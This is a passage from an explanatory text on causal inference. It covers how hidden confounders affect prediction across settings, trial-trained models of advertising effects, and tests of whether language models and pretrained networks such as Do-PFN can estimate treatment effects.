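Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues offer an explanation for these results in *When Shift Happens* (2025), a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They argue that hidden confounders are more common in some places than others, so the relationship between an outcome and its recorded causes changes from place to place, even if the causes work the same way everywhere.

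The tutoring example shows how adding a feature that isn't a cause can make predictions more accurate and more stable. Tutoring helps pupils pass, but in the school where half the pupils were weak, 66% of tutored pupils and 72% of untutored pupils passed. In a school where 70% are weak and teachers assign tutors in the same way, the rates are about 63% and 65%. A model fitted in the first school using only tutoring will therefore predict the wrong rates in the second. Last year's marks don't cause this year's results, but if they identify the weak pupils, a model that uses both marks and tutoring will predict correctly in both schools.

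Reddy and colleagues found the same benefit in simulated data, where adding stand-ins for the hidden confounder reduced prediction errors. On real benchmark datasets, a boosted decision tree model averaged 69.9% accuracy in new domains when it used only the clear causes, 76.7% when it also used the arguable causes, and 77.0% when it used every feature. Most of the gain therefore came from features that may be causes.

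The real data are weaker evidence for hidden confounders. In eight datasets, Reddy and colleagues found that the features, the outcomes and the relationship between them differed between domains, as their explanation predicts. But these differences could have other causes. For example, American states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so identical households in different states could have different outcomes.

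Reddy and colleagues also present a proof that, when a hidden confounder shifts, good prediction requires learning relationships specific to each place. One step relies on the claim that, if the features cause the outcome, knowing the outcome never reduces how much the features reveal about the place. This is false when the outcome almost copies a feature, because the feature then reveals little about the place beyond what the outcome already does. The proof therefore doesn't cover every case, although the tutoring example shows that the problem it describes can occur.

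Predicting well in new places and estimating effects call for different features. High blood pressure helps a model predict who has diabetes, including in a new population, but adjusting for it could distort an estimate of how diet affects diabetes. A model restricted to known causes may support a good estimate of an effect yet predict poorly, both where it was trained and elsewhere.

### Trials as training data

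A model can estimate effects directly if it learns to predict effects measured in trials. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, apply this idea to advertising on Meta's platforms, where adjusting observational data had often given badly wrong estimates. Each training case is a whole advertising campaign, labelled with the number of extra purchases (or other responses) per dollar that the ads produced, as measured in a randomised trial. The model learns to predict this number from the campaign's features, then estimates the effects of campaigns that had no trial.

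The features can include quantities that would be bad to adjust for in an ordinary causal analysis. One is the number of last-click purchases, meaning purchases by people who had recently clicked on the ad. Many of these people would have bought anyway. Across the trials, last-click counts over seven days were on average 1.33 times the true number of extra responses. If a new campaign recorded 300 last-click purchases, a very simple model would divide by 1.33 and estimate that the ads caused about 225. Because the trials supply this correction, last-click purchases can be a biased measure of the effect, as long as their relationship to it is consistent across campaigns.

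The actual model is a random forest, which can apply a different correction to each kind of campaign. Gordon and colleagues trained and tested it on 2,226 trial results, each for one type of response in one experiment. They scored its predictions by R², giving more weight to expensive campaigns. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average effect.

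| What the model used, or where they tested it | R² on held-out trials |
|---|---|
| Last-click purchases taken at face value | 0.19 |
| Only features known before the campaign, such as budget and audience | 0.35 |
| The same features plus the response rate among people eligible to see the ad | 0.46 |
| The same again plus last-click purchases | 0.85 |
| All features | 0.88 |
| All features, trained on 50 trials | 0.37 |
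| All features, trained on 400 trials | 0.72 |
| New campaigns by advertisers in the training data | 0.87 |
| Advertisers not in the training data | 0.72 |

The model was also useful for decisions. If an advertiser judged each campaign by whether it produced enough extra responses per dollar, using the model instead of the trial would change the decision for 8–12% of campaigns, compared with 12–20% for last-click counts.

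Like the effect of tutoring, the relationship between a campaign's features and its effect can change from one setting to another. Last-click counts were 1.2 times the true number of extra responses in online retail, but twice the true number in travel. When the researchers trained the model without any travel campaigns and tested it on travel, R² was 0.56, compared with 0.81 when they trained it on the same number of travel campaigns. For small advertisers, R² fell from 0.86 to 0.30, though only 55 results were for small advertisers.

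A model trained on 2019 campaigns also did worse on campaigns from 2020, with an R² of 0.60 instead of 0.81. All the experiments ran between November 2019 and March 2020, so the two groups were at most a few months apart. Holiday shopping may explain some of the difference. A platform that relied on the model would therefore have to keep running new trials.

The 0.88 warrants some caution. Gordon and colleagues calculated some features from the same people as the trial results, so chance variation could affect both and make the predictions look better than they are. They think this matters little because the median experiment had 7.4 million users. A more serious concern is that the test included only large campaigns whose advertisers had chosen to run a trial. As with the first Opower sites, these advertisers may differ from the rest, and even the "new" advertisers in the test had run trials.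 A platform could check for this by running trials on a random sample of all its campaigns.

Amazon uses a version of the method to measure advertising, and Meta developed a similar one independently. Gordon and colleagues warn that last-click purchases may be much less informative in search advertising, where people who click on an ad are often already looking for the product.

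## Tests of language models and other large pretrained models

Large language models have also learned from trial results, because developers first train them to predict the next word in a vast collection of writing that includes reports of many thousands of experiments. This differs from fitting a network to one school's records. Xia and colleagues proved that such a network can fit the records perfectly and still give wrong answers about interventions.

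Broad training might overcome the limits of passive records in three ways. The training text may report what happened when people intervened. A model that can act, for example by controlling a robot, may learn from the results of its own actions. Researchers can also train a network on simulated data for which they know every effect.

### Forecasts of survey experiments

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the material participants saw and the survey question, and asked how that person would respond. They repeated this for many hypothetical people in each condition and took the difference between the conditions' average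 responses as the predicted effect.

In an earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorised the results.

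The predicted effects were too large, by a factor of about two, according to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. Predictions can correlate highly with the actual effects and still be too large. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. A campaign could use the predictions to pick the best message. But if a message had to gain at least 4 points to be worth its cost, the campaign would wrongly pay for two of them.

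Correlations were lower in a second set of 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, but were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

Other tests also found that models predict the direction of an effect better than its size. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), three models reproduced the directions of the human effects. GPT-5.2 came closest to their sizes, while Gemma's effects were too small and Llama's much too large. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate groups discussing foreign policy, and the effects had the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and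 Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Those experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data.

### When changing the price changes the shopper

In a real pricing experiment, random assignment makes the shoppers who see a high price similar to those who see a low one. When a language model simulates a shopper, it fills in whatever details the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023) showed in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that these details can depend on the treatment.

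One study used GPT-4o mini to simulate shoppers and varied the price of each of 40 grocery products from zero to twice its usual level. When the prompt stated a higher price, the model also gave higher figures for what the shopper had paid last time, what a competing product cost and how many days remained before the product expired. As the price rose, the simulated shoppers became more willing to buy at first and then less willing, while real shoppers in a survey of about 1,000 Americans became less willing.

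The hotel chain's model had a similar problem, because high prices and full hotels occur together in ordinary records. Gui and Toubia trace the error to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is currently priced at $5" could describe a shop where the price happens to be $5 or an experiment that sets it to $5. In Pearl's notation, the correct answer is P(buy | price) in the first case and P(buy | do(price)) in the second. If these probabilities differ, even a very capable model can't get both right from the same prompt.

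Adding more detail to the prompt has its own risks. Describing the shopper's age, income and other traits improved the simulated demand curve but didn't fix it. When the prompt also stated the price of a product competing with Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coke only if it cost no more than its competitor, although real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In another test, Gui and Toubia increased the number of personal traits in the prompt from 14 to 30, and the predictions first improved and then got worse.

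Telling the model that researchers had drawn the price at random, without the shopper knowing, worked better. This reduced errors by between 1% and more than 60% in every GPT model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1.

The explanation also helped after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. Gui and Toubia fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on some of the survey's product categories and tested it on the others. The average error in the chance of buying fell from 0.53 to 0.13 without the explanation and to 0.11 with it. When they added unrelated Amazon purchase records to the training data, the error was 0.23 without the explanation and 0.12 with it. The explanation seems to have helped the model separate experimental data from ordinary sales records.

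### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Researchers often judge simulated people by how closely their answers match those of real people. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether a closer match means better estimates of treatment effects. They used an experiment where 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated each participant's beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental action on scales from 0 to 100.

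| | Average error in individual answers | Average error in effects |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions fitted to human data | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Language models, basic prompt | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Language models, prompt with examples of similar people's answers | 22.8 to 25.0 | Higher than with the basic prompt in 8 of 9 cases |
| Language models, prompt to reason from a psychological theory | Mixed changes | 5.4 to 5.8 |

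The models predicted answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in estimating effects were twice as large. Li and Ji chose the third and fourth prompts using only people who had seen no message, as a researcher without trial results would have to do. Choosing by predictive accuracy alone would have favoured the prompt with examples, which usually made the estimates of effects less accurate. In one case, it raised the error for environmental action from 8 points to 44. Across countries, accuracy in predicting answers was nearly unrelated to accuracy in estimating effects (correlation 0.10).

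One reason is that action and belief were too strongly correlated in the models' simulated data. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was 0.11. In the data simulated with GPT-4o mini, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 when the model was prompted to reason from the theory. A message that changed beliefs would therefore tend to change simulated behaviour more than real behaviour.

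In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) studied actual behaviour using two field trials that encouraged people in Sweden and rural Ghana to get vaccinated against Covid-19. They split each trial into a pilot sample for training, a sample for combining human and simulated data, and a held-out sample for testing. One of the Swedish treatments was a payment of 200 kronor (about $20).

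| Source of the estimate | Effect of the payment on vaccination, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Held-out participants | +4.7 |
| GPT-4o without extra training | +4.2 |
| Four open models trained on related trials and surveys | +45, +20, +8 and −5 |
| The pilot's raw result | +1.6 |
| The same four models trained only on the pilot | +1.6 to +2.8 |

GPT-4o's estimate was close, but OpenAI trained the model after the trial was published, and the estimate was closer to the published result than to the held-out one. The models trained on the pilot predicted vaccination rates well, but their estimates of the effects reflected chance errors in the pilot. In the Ghana pilot, a larger cash payment appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 percentage points, but in the held-out villages it raised vaccination by 11.2.

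These trials are too small to rule out that the tuned models had learned something about the effects. Across the five Swedish treatments, the models' typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, and chance variation in the held-out sample alone could produce an error of up to 3.5 points. But predicting no effect for every treatment also gave an error of 2.3 points, and using the pilot's results directly gave 1.7, so the models showed no detectable improvement over these simpler methods.

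The models could still predict which Swedes would get vaccinated. Training on the pilot reduced the squared error of individual predictions by 15–17% compared with predicting the average rate for each treatment. A regression on answers to four questions about attitudes to vaccines did just as well. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that a 5-point treatment effect changes the squared error by only about 0.002, so a model can predict individual outcomes well and miss the effect entirely.

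Simulated participants can also make a trial's estimate more precise, even if their answers are biased. The analyst measures the bias on people whose real outcomes are known and subtracts it. In Sweden, the gain in precision was equivalent to adding up to 15% more human participants, or about 250 people. The regression on attitudes gave similar gains.

### Forecasts by current models

Newer models do considerably better when asked to forecast a study's results directly. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave several models the plans economists had registered before their studies. Nearly all the studies were randomised. Their results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended, and the models had no internet access.

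GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Half its forecasts were within about 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, or 2.7 percentage points for an outcome that half of people have, such as passing an exam. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its forecasts were slightly too spread out, since a forecast 1 point higher went with a reported effect about 0.86 points higher. This exaggeration was much smaller than GPT-4's, which was twofold.

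The models' predicted ranges were also a useful guide to their errors. For every model except the oldest, GPT-5.1, ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83% of them, and wider ranges were associated with larger errors.

Forecasts like these don't need records of the people affected. They presumably work because the models were trained on text about many earlier interventions, much as the advertising model learned from past trials, so their accuracy depends on how well those earlier results apply to the new intervention. Vivalt's sample contains studies with detailed plans and results that matched those plans, which may be easier to forecast than most. Errors did tend to be smaller for studies with longer plans. An error of 2.7 points would also be more than half the effect of the Swedish payment, which was 4.7 points.

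A model may forecast a trial's result accurately while using little information about the treatment. For example, it might predict a small benefit because benefits are usually small in trials of that disease. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested for this by having each model predict the difference in outcomes between two groups in a clinical trial, once with the treatments named and once with them hidden. The test covered 878 differences from 655 trials. Koyun's measure, interventional skill, is the proportion by which naming the treatments reduces prediction error.

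| Model | Error removed with treatments hidden | Error removed with treatments shown | Interventional skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional model trained on earlier trials | 30% | 21% | −0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 |

The middle columns use the average result of earlier trials as the baseline. Claude Sonnet 5's error was 54% of the baseline error when its input left out the treatments and 43% when it included them, so its skill is 1 − 43/54 = 0.20. By the usual standard, all four models seem able to predict treatment effects, but the conventional model did better with no input identifying the treatment.

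Claude Sonnet 5 did use the treatment sensibly. When Koyun swapped the two groups' treatments, the predicted difference changed sign in 86% of cases. The score of 0.20 may also be too low, because the rest of a trial's description often reveals the treatment. A language model identified the class of the hidden drug 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

However, some of the results may have been in Claude Sonnet 5's training data. Koyun could rule this out only for Llama, on 217 differences from trials that finished after its training data ended. Llama's skill on these differences was 0.01 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.12), which is too imprecise to show whether memorization affects skill.

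A language model could also help with an ordinary analysis of records by listing likely confounders, which the records alone can't identify. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024) tested this in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* using the Coronary Drug Project, a heart disease study for which experts had published such lists. The models were only slightly more likely to pick the experts' confounders than other variables, and their answers changed with the order of the multiple-choice options. Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

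### What a successful agent must have learned

Some mathematical results seem to suggest the opposite, because they show that capable agents (any systems that choose actions) must have learned how their surroundings work. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent chooses well under a wide range of interventions on its surroundings, then for almost all environments of the type they study, one could reconstruct an approximate causal model from its choices. The closer those choices are to the best possible, the more accurate the reconstruction. The proof assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect the variables it needs to know about, and that different interventions sometimes require different choices.

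In the tutoring example, suppose an agent can accept a bet that wins $3 if a randomly chosen pupil passes and loses $7 if the pupil fails. The bet is worth taking if the chance of passing is above 70%.

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has tutoring | 75% pass, so accept | 66% pass, so refuse |
| Nobody has tutoring | 60% pass, so refuse | 72% pass, so accept |

An agent that bets correctly in both situations reveals which school it is in, and an observer could work out the pass rates from enough of these bets. So the theorem shows what a successful agent has learned. Because the two schools' records are identical, though, the agent can't have learned the right bets from this passive data alone. It must have had other information, such as experimental results, or made a correct assumption.

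*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. The proof assumes a fully visible environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules and a way to get from any state to any other. If an agent reliably achieves a wide enough range of long goals, its choices contain a model of how likely each action is to lead to each state. The model is more accurate when the agent fails less often and can handle longer goals.

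To see how someone could extract the model, suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. We let the agent choose between two goals for its next 100 pulls, which are to have the door open at most k times or more than k times. A good agent will pick the second goal when k is 50 and the first when k is 90. We can estimate the probability from the value of k at which it switches, which is around 70. An agent that can achieve only one-step goals does not have to contain such a model.

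An agent that learns by acting can satisfy these conditions because each action is a small experiment. A model trained only on text might also satisfy them, since text includes reports of experiments, but accurate word prediction isn't enough to show that it does.

Passive training can also teach a model how to experiment. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert who intervened on several variables to find out which ones mattered, then used the results. The agents later did the same with causal links absent from their training. They had learned the strategy passively, but still had to run new experiments to discover the new links. The researchers also found that a language model could apply such a strategy after seeing a few examples, especially if the examples included explanations.

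### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and colleagues, 2025) shows that a passive predictor can be accurate without learning the law behind its data. The researchers trained a network to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately, and then tested whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, in which the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

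Their test gives a trained network a small amount of information about a new task and examines how it fills in the rest. A network that had based its predictions on Newton's law should easily extend a few examples of forces to other cases, but this one did not. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its force predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

The failure matters for interventions because many rules can describe undisturbed orbits. Someone who knows only that a planet follows a certain ellipse can predict its position for years, but can't tell how the orbit would change if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. We can calculate that change from Newton's law. The result covers only the networks tested, so other networks might still learn the law by predicting orbits. Networks that did better on tests of this kind also did better on new tasks that depended on the same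 underlying rules, after further training on those tasks.

### Networks trained on simulated effects

Researchers can also train a network to estimate effects directly. *Do-PFN* (2025) describes one that belongs to the same family as TabPFN, the pretrained predictor that Jung and colleagues used. Its training repeats four steps across millions of simulated worlds:

1. Draw a structural causal model at random.
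2. Generate observational records from it.
3. Set the treatment to a chosen value in the same model and generate the resulting outcomes.
4. Adjust the network so that it predicts those outcomes better from the observational records.

An analyst then gives the trained network a real dataset, and the network estimates the effect of an intervention in one pass, with no further training. The analyst doesn't have to choose an estimation method or draw a causal diagram.

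The choice of simulated worlds still builds in the assumptions. The network is trained on many worlds that could have produced similar records, and it learns to predict roughly the average of their effects, weighted by how often each world came up. Suppose half the training worlds that match the tutoring records are like School A and half are like School B. The best estimate is then (15 − 6)/2 = +4.5 points. If nine in ten are like School B, it is 0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 6 = −3.9 points. Records of more pupils would not change either figure.

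CausalPFN, a similar network from 2025, relies on a stricter assumption. Its developers trained it on simulated worlds where unconfoundedness holds, so such a network should estimate about −6 from tutoring records that omit preparedness, even if the records came from School A.

A network like Do-PFN can represent uncertainty by predicting a range of outcomes. In the tutoring case, a good range would include the outcomes at both schools. But the range also depends on the training worlds, so if none of them resembled School A, the network could predict a narrow range that misses the true outcome there.

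Do-PFN's developers tested it on simulated data and on two real datasets whose causal diagrams are widely agreed. Success on the simulated data shows that the network can estimate effects in settings like the simulated ones, but most analysts need estimates for settings where nobody knows the diagram. Before using such a network, an analyst would want to know how often its training simulations included hidden confounders and how strong those confounders were. The analyst could then ask the people who chose the treatments, such as teachers or doctors, whether confounding in their setting is similar.
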